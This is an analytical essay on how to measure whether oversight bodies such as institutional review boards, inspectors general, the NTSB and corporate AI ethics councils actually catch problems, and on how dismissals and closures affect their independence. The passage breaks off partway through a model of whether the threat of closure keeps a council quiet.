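The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, tested institutional review boards (IRBs) with a fictitious study between January 2008 and March 2009. Its investigators invented a medical device company with fictitious officers and a mailbox as its business address. The company's product, a device to help women heal after surgery, matched several of the FDA's published examples of significant-risk devices. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes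 how the team wrote a deliberately vague research plan from material on the internet and forged a CV and a medical licence for the researcher. The team sent the plan to three independent IRBs, which are private boards that do not belong to the organisation whose research they review, and communicated with them only by e-mail or fax.

One board approved the study unanimously, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The company had told the board that the FDA had cleared the device for sale. Nobody at the board checked the FDA's online database, which showed no such clearance, and the board took the claim as proof that the device needed no further risk assessment. The plan mentioned animal studies, but the board never saw any evidence of them. The board did ask the company to rewrite the consent form so that someone with a fifth-grade education could read it.

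The other two boards asked questions that the investigators lacked the expertise to answer. One asked for the results of the animal tests, and an employee there later called the plan "junk". The other asked for the diagram on which the researcher would record his incisions. A member of that board, who said he had reviewed research for 15 years, called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the members had voted unanimously to reject it. The investigators withdrew the plan from both boards.

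How well the three boards performed depends on which problem one counts. Two noticed that the study was dangerous, but none questioned the forged CV or licence or noticed that the researcher did not exist.

The investigators also tested the system around the boards. They created a fake IRB, again with only a mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. The investigators turned the company away and destroyed its documents. They had registered the fake IRB with HHS through an online form. Before an organisation can receive federal money for research on people, it must give an "assurance", a promise to follow the federal rules. The fake device company applied for one, naming the fake IRB in its application, and HHS approved it.

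Three HHS employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month. Officials told GAO that they did not check whether the information was true, and that an assurance was not a meaningful protection against this kind of manipulation. They expected that a fraudster would be caught later, when applying for a grant. But staff at one board that rejected the device said the assurance number on the company's website had made the company look credible.

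ProPublica identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, in Colorado. Coast had also reviewed experimental drugs for major pharmaceutical companies and appeared on more than 70 assurances. It admitted that it had overestimated how well its members' credentials protected the system, and said it was reforming its reviews. In April 2009 it announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

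The test proved that a functioning IRB could approve a dangerous study from a company that did not exist, but not how often this happens. The investigators chose boards with relatively light paperwork, and these may have been laxer than most. Even if they had chosen at random, one failure among three boards would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A better estimate would need dozens of boards and a range of flaws, including subtle ones, because a board could catch a device as bad as the bogus one and still miss a slightly excessive dose in a competent plan.

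### Second inspections and later discoveries

Planting a case is difficult when the overseer visits real places, because it could mean sabotaging an aircraft, for example. An alternative is to send a second team to a random sample of the same sites without telling it what the first team found. If the second team confirms 40 violations and the first had recorded 24 of them, the first team's detection rate is about 60 per cent. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat repeated measurements in this way to check private auditors' reports on factory pollution.

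The second visit has to come soon after the first, because a factory may fix or create a fault in between. It also helps if the second team has more time or better instruments. Otherwise both teams may miss the same hidden violations, and the first team will seem more thorough than it was.

Many oversight bodies already undergo outside checks that resemble second inspections but don't measure whether the body finds problems. CIGIE reports that federal audit offices must have an external peer review at least once every three years. The reviewers assess whether the office complies with government auditing standards. An office could follow those standards carefully and still audit the wrong programmes.

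An accident can reveal problems that an oversight body missed. After the Alaska Airlines door-plug accident, the NTSB found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. It blamed the accident mainly on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. But it also faulted the FAA, whose audits had not identified repeated problems with how Boeing recorded the removal of parts or made sure that Boeing fixed them. Without the accident, the FAA's record might have looked clean. Kutz describes a similar failure by an IRB. In 2002 a man died in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug. The drug's warning label listed some of the serious side effects, but the IRB had not made sure that participants knew about them.

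Such cases show that an overseer missed something, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it finds problems. If an inspector finds a loose bolt and a mechanic tightens it, the bolt causes no accident, so a sample of accidents consists largely of the inspector's failures. Hindsight can also make a warning look more obvious than it was. A fairer source would reveal problems whether or not the overseer had caught them, such as a company's complete internal records released in a lawsuit. A researcher could list every serious defect in those records and count how many the overseer recorded at the time.

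### Two independent reviewers

If two reviewers examine the same material separately, the overlap between their findings can provide an estimate of how many problems both missed. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

Suppose that Ann finds 30 problems in a company's files, Ben finds 20, and 12 problems appear on both lists. Ann found 12 of Ben's 20, or 60 per cent. If Ben's list is a fair sample of all the problems, Ann's detection rate is about 60 per cent overall, and her 30 findings imply that about 50 problems exist. By the same reasoning, Ben found 12 of Ann's 30, so his rate is about 40 per cent. In general,

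*N* = *a* × *b* / *m* = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

where *a* and *b* are the two reviewers' totals, *m* is the number they share and *N* is the estimate of all the problems. Together, Ann and Ben found 38 different problems, so about 12 remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, chance alone could easily move the estimate of 50 by about a dozen in either direction.

The method assumes that Ben is as likely to find the problems Ann found as the ones she missed. It also assumes that both see the same files, do not compare notes, and report only real problems. In practice, some problems are easier for everyone to find than others, so the lists overlap too much. This makes *N* too low and both detection rates too high. For example, if the company had another 50 problems that it never wrote down, Ann and Ben would produce the same lists, but the true total would be 100 and their true rates 30 and 20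 per cent.

In GAO's test of IRBs, the two stricter boards shared a blind spot. Both saw that the device was dangerous, but both accepted the forged licence, so comparing their objections would not have revealed the problem with it. Specialisation causes the opposite error. If Ann reads the accounts and Ben reads the safety reports, they will share few findings, and the formula will greatly overestimate the number of undiscovered problems.

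The estimate more often overstates the detection rate than understates it, which favors an overseer trying to show that it misses little. A low estimate is still useful to a critic because it is hard to dismiss when the most likely bias would have raised it. Reviewers with different training and sources of information make the estimate more reliable, provided that each looks for every kind of problem.

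### What research shows about IRBs

IRBs have existed for half a century, but researchers have rarely measured whether they protect anyone. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 empirical studies of research ethics review, published from 1979 to 2014. None was a controlled trial of review procedures. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of the boards' decisions, but none of these defined those terms precisely. About three-quarters looked at administrative processes, such as how long approval took or, in one study, how many sheets of paper were involved. Only seven studied research participants.

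One of the few studies to follow research after approval examined a British committee in the 1970s. It reported that researchers had completed 43 per cent of the approved projects and abandoned 20 per cent, and that most of the others were still under way. These figures are weak evidence of whether anyone came to harm.

Other reviews have reached similar conclusions. Christine Grady, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health, reviewed more than 40 studies with a colleague and found that none tried to measure effectiveness, according to CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) examined 38 studies of members' expertise and training and found little evidence about what kind of membership makes a board most effective.

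Researchers have better evidence about what boards discuss. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at large medical institutions. The panels consistently discussed the consent form and asked for changes to it in 88 per cent of cases. Half of the reviews did not compare the risks of the proposed research with its benefits, although federal rules make that comparison a condition of approval. Some members may have weighed the risks privately while reading the plan. Even so, the pattern resembles the bogus device case, in which the board corrected the wording of the consent form but approved the device despite the danger.

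Federal inspections of institutional review boards (IRBs) check whether a board follows the regulations. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the United States has about 2,300 IRBs. The HHS office that protects research subjects aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. Neither agency had assessed how well IRBs protect people.

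GAO recommended that the agencies look for ways to measure IRB effectiveness, and suggested mock research plans as one way to do it. The agencies consulted experts in 2023 and 2024 but did not adopt a new method. Effectiveness is hard to measure because serious injuries in research are rare and the law does not allow a comparison group of studies that skip review. Mock plans would avoid both problems, though they would take up some of reviewers' time. Until someone tries them on a large scale, nobody can say with much confidence whether the typical IRB catches most dangerous studies or only a few.

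### Whether deterrence matters more than detection

An overseer might do its job well and still find little, because people behave better when they expect to be caught. Hudak and Wallack acknowledge that their measure of returns excludes deterrence. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, writes that her agency measures success "in what does not occur". If prevention is the goal, it may seem wrong to judge an overseer by what it detects.

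A good objection to counting findings is that an overseer that detects more fraud may also deter more, leaving less to find. Suppose that an agency would have 100 frauds a year with no overseer, and one fewer for every percentage point of the overseer's detection rate. An overseer with a 20 per cent detection rate then faces 80 frauds and finds 16. An overseer with an 80 per cent rate faces 20 frauds and also finds 16. The last two rows of the table show what tests of each overseer would reveal, on average.

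| | Weak overseer | Strong overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 20% | 80% |
| Frauds that exist | 80 | 20 |
| Frauds found | 16 | 16 |
| Frauds left undiscovered | 64 | 4 |
| Caught out of 25 planted cases | 5 | 20 |
| Found by a second team that catches half | 40, of which 8 already known | 10, of which 8 already known |

Planted cases or a second team would tell these two overseers apart, even if their annual reports looked identical. Planted cases work because the tester decides how many there are, so deterrence cannot reduce the number. The second team's results give both the detection rate and, by the two-reviewer formula, the total number of frauds.

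A low number of frauds does not prove that the overseer deterred anyone, since the agency may employ honest people. To test for deterrence, researchers would need to vary the chance of inspection, preferably at random, and see whether the number of existing problems changed. They might find that an overseer deters people through its fearsome reputation despite a poor detection rate. Such an overseer would miss many planted cases, even though a second team found little wrong at the agency. It could keep order on a small budget for a time, but the deterrence would fade once people noticed how seldom anyone got caught.

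Deterrence also requires people to know that they are doing something wrong. A contractor tempted to pad an invoice may think about the inspector general, but a researcher who does not realise that a device could cause a fatal infection has no reason to worry about discovery, and neither does a mechanic who forgets a bolt. The objection is therefore strongest for IGs, who handle a good deal of deliberate fraud, and weaker for IRBs and accident boards. An accident board prevents crashes mainly by finding their causes and persuading others to remove them. Its acceptance rate is useful evidence of how well it persuades, but not of whether it found the right causes.

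## Who appoints and removes the overseers

Hardly anyone has measured what share of problems oversight bodies find, so people usually judge them by their independence instead. Independence covers at least three arrangements: who appoints the overseer, who can dismiss the overseer (on what grounds and with how much notice), and, though charters rarely mention it, whom the overseer must please to win reappointment or a later job.

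An official can be protected from dismissal but still need reappointment, or the reverse. The President appoints the Comptroller General, who runs GAO, to a single 15-year term that only Congress can end early, so the holder has little reason to seek the President's favor. An NTSB member serves five years and may want another term. An IG at a large department has no fixed term and so never needs reappointment, but the President can dismiss the IG after giving notice.

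An acting IG who wants the permanent post needs the President's nomination, and so has a reason to avoid offending the administration. Charles Edwards, the acting IG at Homeland Security whose conduct a Senate subcommittee criticised in 2014, was seeking that nomination when, according to whistleblowers cited by Hudak and Wallack, he ordered staff to remove potentially damaging information about the Secret Service. Ambition may not explain what he did, and some acting officials don't want the permanent post.

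### Measuring independence in practice

*The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General* (Kempf and Cabrera, 2019) measures how independent these offices are in practice, not just under statute. Kempf and Cabrera studied 54 offices that existed for the whole period from April 2005 to September 2015, and counted the audits completed and investigations closed in each office's 21 half-yearly reports. They then checked whether output changed when the presidency, the majority in Congress or the agency's leadership changed. Large swings at those times would suggest that the legal protections do not fully insulate the offices.

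The output of inspector general (IG) offices varied with who was president and with how close an office was to the president, though audits and investigations followed different patterns. Offices led by IGs appointed by the president with the Senate's consent produced more than those led by IGs appointed by the agency head.

That difference fits the idea that overseers work less freely when the head of the organisation they oversee appoints them. However, the President appoints IGs mainly at large departments, which have more to audit, so it is hard to isolate the effect of who appoints them. The swings between presidents are also ambiguous. Kempf and Cabrera had no evidence that anyone directed the offices' work, and a new administration can create work for auditors by spending money, as the Obama administration did with the 2009 stimulus.

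Hudak and Wallack studied political pressure from inside the overseen agency. They compared the financial returns of 19 IG offices with three measures of politicisation: the ratio of political appointees to career managers, the number of appointees, and the number confirmed by the Senate. Higher values on each measure went with lower returns, and the link was strongest for Senate-confirmed appointees. Hudak and Wallack concluded that appointees hinder IGs, for instance by stalling investigations or making staff unavailable.

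The evidence is weaker than the conclusion. These are simple correlations, and the agencies differ in many other ways. A few of the averages for 2004 to 2014 show the difficulty:

| Overseen agency | Appointees per career manager | IG's return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security Administration | 0.08 | $39.80 |
| Housing and Urban Development | 0.91 | $26.30 |
| Tax administration (Treasury) | 0.01 | $1.80 |
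| State Department | 1.34 | $1.00 |

Social Security and State fit the theory, while housing and tax administration contradict it. Across all 19 averages, the correlation between the ratio and the return is about −0.2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation is roughly zero without Social Security and Veterans Affairs, which both pay very large sums in benefits. This check does not cover the number of Senate-confirmed appointees, for which the study reported its strongest result.

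Hudak and Wallack also expected politics to do more damage where an IG had few staff. When they divided the offices by number of employees, they found the opposite: the correlation between Senate-confirmed appointees and returns was −0.22 in the smaller offices and −0.40 in the larger ones. They then divided the offices by staff relative to the size of the agency, and this time the effect was more than four times as strong in the understaffed offices. The second measure is more sensible, since 100 auditors can watch a small commission better than they can watch the Pentagon. But because the expected result appeared only after they changed the measure, it needs to be confirmed on new data.

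### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those of all but two cabinet departments. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. The agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings.

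The mass dismissal had a partial precedent in 1981, when Ronald Reagan removed the IGs he had inherited and later reappointed some of them, though *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) calls the recent dismissal unprecedented. After 1981 Congress tightened the 1978 Act, which had required a president only to tell Congress the reasons for a removal. It added the 30 days' notice in 2008, and in 2022, after Trump had removed several IGs in his first term, it required detailed reasons specific to each case. In January 2025 Congress received neither the notice nor the reasons.

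Eight of the 17 sued in February. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, Judge Ana Reyes denied their request for emergency relief, and on 24 September 2025 she refused to reinstate them. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports that she wrote it was "obvious" that the President had broken the law. But an injunction requires an injury that later compensation cannot repair, and she held that losing 30 days in office did not meet that test. If she had reinstated the IGs, the President could have sent Congress the required notice and dismissed them again a month later.

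By June 2025 the President had nominated successors for four of the eight posts. His nominee for the Department of Labor, Anthony D'Esposito, was a former Republican congressman, although the statute calls for inspectors general to be chosen without regard to party. A partisan background doesn't prove that someone will audit badly, but the nomination shows that the statute does little to restrict a president whose choices the Senate is willing to confirm.

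Reyes put off the remaining claims, including back pay, until the Supreme Court had ruled in a related case. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for arguments over a final judgment. Whatever she decides about the money, the notice rule did not keep anyone in office. The rule can still be a political obstacle if the President obeys it, because it gives members of Congress a month to object and requires him to put a reason on record. But the 17 dismissals showed that he could ignore it and still remove people from office.

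An eighteenth dismissal was more clearly connected to a finding. The IG of the US Agency for International Development reported on the harm done by the administration's funding freeze and mass firings at the agency, and the President dismissed him shortly afterwards. Eichenthal and colleagues, one of whom is New York State's inspector general, call this retaliation, and the timing supports that view. Other IGs could reasonably have taken the dismissal as a warning.

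It is unclear from the published totals whether IG offices now find less. The offices reported potential savings of about $71.1 billion for fiscal year 2024 and $65.6 billion for 2025. This 8 per cent fall is small compared with the usual year-to-year changes, and the 2025 total includes nearly four months of work from before the dismissals. The offices also employed more than 14,000 people, who could continue their audits under an acting head.

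Dollar totals could easily fail to show the damage. An office with a cautious leader might keep recovering overpayments from contractors while avoiding any subject that would embarrass the department's secretary. A better test would compare how many reports criticise the current leadership's decisions in the offices that lost their IGs and in those that kept them.

### Accident boards and *Trump v. Slaughter*

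On paper, NTSB members had stronger protection than IGs, because the President could remove them only for certain reasons. Congress wanted the board to be free to criticise other parts of the government. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The NTSB, then part of the same department as the FAA, recommended changes to the door within weeks, but the FAA relied on the manufacturer to make improvements voluntarily. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people aboard. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 declared that no agency could do the board's work properly unless it was totally separate from every other agency.

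The DC-10 case supports separation less than it first appears to. The board identified the fault and recommended a remedy while still part of the department. The failure was in the FAA's response, and separation did not give the board power to overrule the FAA.

For half a century the rule on removal faced no real test. On 5 May 2025, the White House dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, with immediate effect, in a brief email that gave no grounds. Brown, a Democrat, sued. Fortune (2025) reported that experts could not remember anyone being fired from the board before.

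The White House dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in March 2026. Three days later a spokesman accused him of drinking on the job, harassing staff, misusing government resources and missing at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied the allegations (Funk, 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'*). If they were true, the old rule would have allowed his removal for neglect of duty or malfeasance. A requirement of cause still allows the removal of bad overseers, and it lets a judge check whether the stated reason is real.

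The Supreme Court undermined that protection on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, without the cause that the FTC's statute required. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the six-justice majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so anyone who exercises part of it must answer to him, and he must therefore be able to remove them at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues in federal court, and the majority considered all of these executive. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the FTC's members.

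On the day of the ruling, the Court upheld removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve in a separate case. It did not decide how far Congress may protect "inferior officers", who work under a superior answerable to the President. IGs might belong in that group, since they work under the general supervision of an agency head. A month before the ruling, Eichenthal and colleagues had proposed giving IGs fixed terms and allowing their removal only for cause. The fate of that proposal may depend on how far Congress may protect inferior officers and whether IGs are among them.

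The NTSB was a harder case than the FTC. It writes no safety rules, but it can issue subpoenas and decides appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended. In a brief for Brown, Democracy Forward (2025) argued that Congress may protect the members of expert boards that do not wield substantial executive power. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, a district court held on 31 October 2026 that NTSB members do wield executive power under *Slaughter*, and it dismissed his case.

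The majority's concern with accountability has some merit. Voters can blame a president for a badly run agency only if the president controls it, and an overseer nobody can dismiss may become idle or abusive. But presidential control creates a particular problem for an oversight body. The NTSB may have to conclude that the FAA, whose head the President appoints, helped to cause a crash. A board member who expects to be fired for that conclusion has a reason to soften it.

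Congress still has some ways to limit a president's influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules, which set how many members must be present, or votes that need support from both parties. The NTSB already has a quorum of three, but such a rule can also weaken the board. *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August that the vice chairman's departure would leave only three members unless another joined before 2 October. One more dismissal would then stop the board from voting on reports, even if its investigators kept working.

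The different protections for IGs and NTSB members made little practical difference in 2025, when a short email was enough to remove either. Before then, IGs had usually stayed on when the presidency changed, and presidents had left NTSB members alone, mostly because dismissing an overseer was politically damaging. Much of the practical independence of both offices depended on presidents wanting to avoid that damage.

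### How the Columbia board gained independence

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's independence changed during its inquiry, which is rare for an oversight body. The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. That day NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, activated the board under a plan the agency had drawn up after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA chose the chairman, retired admiral Harold Gehman, and wrote the charter. The board was to report to O'Keefe and rely on NASA for support staff.

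Members of Congress complained that NASA was in effect investigating itself. O'Keefe revised the charter within weeks, giving the board more control over its staff and report. The board grew to 13 members, adding outsiders such as the physicist Douglas Osheroff and the former astronaut Sally Ride, who had served on the Challenger commission. Gehman asked NASA to remove from the investigation managers who had been responsible for the flight.

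The board's report, published in August 2003, traced the physical cause of the Columbia accident to a piece of insulating foam that struck the left wing during launch, but gave as much weight to NASA's organisation. Engineers had wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers had not pursued them. The safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money and had too little authority to challenge it. The board recommended a separate technical authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs.

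An agency's own board would probably have struggled to publish such conclusions under the original charter. But Gehman led the board under both versions, so nobody knows what he would have written under the original. The revisions also did not make the board fully independent. NASA put the civilian members on its payroll, and hundreds of NASA engineers supported the investigation.

The only NASA official on the board, Scott Hubbard, also supplied some of the best evidence. Shuttle managers had doubted that light foam could break the hard edge of a wing. Hubbard, who ran a NASA research centre, directed tests in which a gas gun fired foam at wing panels. In July 2003 one shot punched a hole about 16 inches across.

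### What distance costs

Hubbard's tests illustrate the main objection to making overseers as independent as possible. To record a finding, an overseer has to learn of the problem and then be willing to write it down, so

detection rate = share of problems learned of × share of those recorded

Suppose that an overseer that works closely with an agency learns of 80 per cent of the agency's problems but, out of loyalty or fear, records only 30 per cent of those. It then records 24 per cent of all the problems. A fully independent overseer records 90 per cent of what it learns, but learns of only 20 per cent of the problems because it doesn't know the agency and nobody there trusts it. It records 18 per cent of all the problems, fewer than the first overseer. One that learned as much as the first and recorded as freely as the second would record 72 per cent.

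Independence mostly affects what overseers are willing to record. It can also help them learn of problems, because employees may confide more readily in someone who doesn't work for their boss. But it doesn't give overseers technical knowledge, and an agency that sees its IG as an enemy may answer questions slowly or not at all. IGs told Hudak and Wallack that they worried more from day to day about obstruction from inside agencies than about IGs abusing their position.

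Paul Light's *Monitoring Government* (1993), a study of the IGs' early years, found that some of their supporters in Congress wanted a lone wolf who would expose wrongdoing, while others wanted a strong right arm for the agency head. An IG who advises the agency head can point out a flaw while officials are still designing a programme, when it is easier to fix, but may later have to audit a decision that he or she helped to make. Light found that IGs had concentrated on enforcing rules, which gave them savings and convictions to report, and had done less to examine whether agencies had the staff and systems to run their programmes well.

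The IG Act is meant to preserve an IG's relationships with both the agency head and Congress. An IG who finds an especially serious problem must report it to the agency head at once, and the agency head then has seven days to send the report to Congress. IGs have rarely used this procedure, but the possibility gives an agency head a reason to cooperate before an IG resorts to it.

Another compromise is to limit how long an overseer stays in one place. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its inspectors at nuclear power plants full time and normally moves them within seven years. They have time to learn which equipment keeps failing and which managers cut corners, and they know their next posting will come from the commission rather than the plant.

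## Ethics councils their companies could close

When President Trump dismissed inspectors general in January 2025, their offices kept working. Their staff kept the files and the legal powers, and a successor could finish a half-done audit. Closing an oversight body leaves nobody to finish its work or to answer for dropping it. Only Congress can close an IG's office or the NTSB, but a company can close its own ethics council at any time.

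The power to abolish a body also weakens any rule that protects its members. Suppose a charter lets a company dismiss a council member only for misconduct. A dismissed member could demand to see the evidence. But the company could close the whole council without evidence against anyone, and it can usually cite a reorganisation or a change of strategy as the reason.

Google, Axon and DeepMind Health each set up a group of outside advisers between 2016 and 2019, and none of the three groups still exists. DeepMind Health was a unit of the London AI company DeepMind that worked with British hospitals. The starting terms in the table come from Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) and the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017).

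| | Google's council | Axon's board | DeepMind Health's reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Advise on hard questions under Google's AI principles | Advise on AI products for police, with no power to approve them | Scrutinise the unit's work, on an agenda they set themselves |
| Members | Eight, named by Google | Eleven in 2019; Axon picked the first, and the board ratified later ones | Nine, picked by DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman |
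| Pay | Not announced | $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings | None at first, apart from travel expenses |
| Access | Not announced | Detailed answers from engineers and product managers | Broad access, including unredacted contracts; £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts |
| Publication | Google planned a report summarising the discussions | Public reports, but silence about products still in development | Annual report required; free to speak to the press |

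### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. The members included a behavioural economist, a philosopher and a former US deputy secretary of state. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reports that the agenda included military uses of AI and the ways AI could help authoritarian states.

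Another member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on gay and transgender people, immigration and the environment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. A different member resigned. On 4 April Google wrote in a note added to its announcement that the council could not work as the company had wanted "in the current environment", so it was ending the council and would find other ways to get outside opinions. VentureBeat reported that the council had never held a formal meeting.

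The council's closure is weak evidence that companies punish overseers for what they find, because the council never examined anything. It does show how convenient abolition can be, since employees wanted one member, James, removed and Google dissolved the whole council. VentureBeat gave Google some credit for listening to dissent, but if Google had bound itself to keep the council, it would have had to defend James or replace her.

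The council might not have achieved much in any case. Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, told MIT Technology Review that four meetings a year were unlikely to change how a company develops its products. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, thought such a council needs the authority to refuse projects.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon sells Tasers, body cameras and software to police forces. When it launched its ethics board in 2018, Axon promised one or two public reports a year. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates it invited declined to join, some because of the confidentiality agreement, which let members discuss a product only after Axon had made it public.

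Axon's AI ethics board concluded in its first report, in June 2019, that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and asked the company not to develop face-matching products. According to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*, Axon agreed, given the state of the technology at the time. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, organised the board's meetings and produced its reports.

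Axon later withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. It also disconnected a feature of Axon Citizen, its service for gathering evidence from the public, after the board raised concerns, including about protection for people who reported police misconduct (Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*). At other times, Axon rejected the board's advice.

Axon and its AI ethics board fell out over a drone armed with a Taser. After studying the idea for more than a year, the board considered a narrow pilot in spring 2022, in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) records that the board voted 8–4 against the pilot and specified the controls it would want if Axon went ahead anyway.

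On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan. The company would install Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras streaming live video. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, said he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board, a step its operating principles required (The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023)).

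Nine of the 12 members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the Taser drone project. Smith had argued that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). He called the resignations unfortunate and said the members had left before the company could address their technical questions. Friedman objected that Axon had no need to rush because it would have nothing to install for a couple of years (Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*).

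That September, Axon introduced a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council to advise on "a limited number of products per year". The company calls it independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the council on Axon's website.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

The reviewers at DeepMind Health had more freedom than Axon's board. Suleyman wrote that he wanted people who could be angry and critical, and he talked the company's lawyers out of requiring a confidentiality agreement.

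The reviewers used much of their budget to hire outsiders. They asked three security firms to bid, and the winner spent two weeks testing the data centre and the software behind Streams, an app that alerts doctors to signs of kidney damage. It found 11 weaknesses, one of medium severity and the rest minor. Product design specialists noticed that clinicians could not use the app while wearing surgical gloves. The reviewers themselves criticised DeepMind for doing too little to engage the public about its links with Google, which had bought it in 2014. They went over budget in the first year, spending £59,315, and DeepMind agreed to cover the difference.

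The most serious problem connected with the Streams app came to light through the press rather than the panel. In late 2015, before the panel existed, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients so it could test the app. *New Scientist* drew attention to the arrangement in April 2016.

The reviewers commissioned a legal opinion on DeepMind's part in it. The lawyer concluded that DeepMind had acted only on the hospital's behalf, so any breach of data protection law was a matter for the hospital. The reviewers had seen the contracts and the correspondence, but they said they had no role in reviewing the hospital and did not pursue the question. In July 2017, the day before they published, the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, ruled that the hospital, the Royal Free, had broken it.

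In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked whether Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, could order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do. The unit had also made ethical commitments that went beyond the law, and the panel asked, "could this all be ended?" It recommended looking for ways to make the promises hold under new managers or owners.

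By then the panel's terms had changed. Reviewers would receive £6,157 a year. They had to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual review, and a DeepMind executive had the final say on new members. The company still welcomed the criticism publicly, and King (2018) wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the panel's "robust challenges" made DeepMind Health better.

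Five months later DeepMind closed the panel. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google, whose scale would help the app reach far more patients. DeepMind said the panel focused too heavily on the UK and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*.

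That reason may well be sincere, since experts on Britain's health service would have known less about hospitals abroad. But Google could have added members from other countries, and the reviewers wrote their principles to apply anywhere. In 2017 the reviewers thanked DeepMind for its assurance that the funding was an "ongoing commitment". The funding lasted another 16 months. The Information Commissioner's office, which had legal powers, said it expected the measures from its audits to stay in place after the move.

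### Internal ethics and safety teams

Companies have also closed teams of their own employees. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023 during wider job cuts, though it kept a separate office that sets its rules for responsible AI. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left, and said it would spread the work across its research groups. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the company had put products ahead of safety.

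Miles Brundage, who had resigned from Axon's board with eight other members, left OpenAI in October 2024, saying he wanted more freedom to publish. The company then broke up the group he worked with, which studied how ready OpenAI and the world were for more advanced AI.

Managers direct such teams, so the teams are not oversight bodies in the same sense as a panel of outsiders. But when a company closes a team, it can likewise say that the work continues elsewhere, and outsiders will find that hard to check.

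### Whether the threat of closure keeps a council quiet

A council that its company can close at will has a reason to ration its criticism. Suppose that raising an objection would do good worth *g*, but would also increase the chance of closure by *q*. If the council survives, its members expect it to do further good worth *V*. Members who care only about results will object only if

*g* > *q* × *V*

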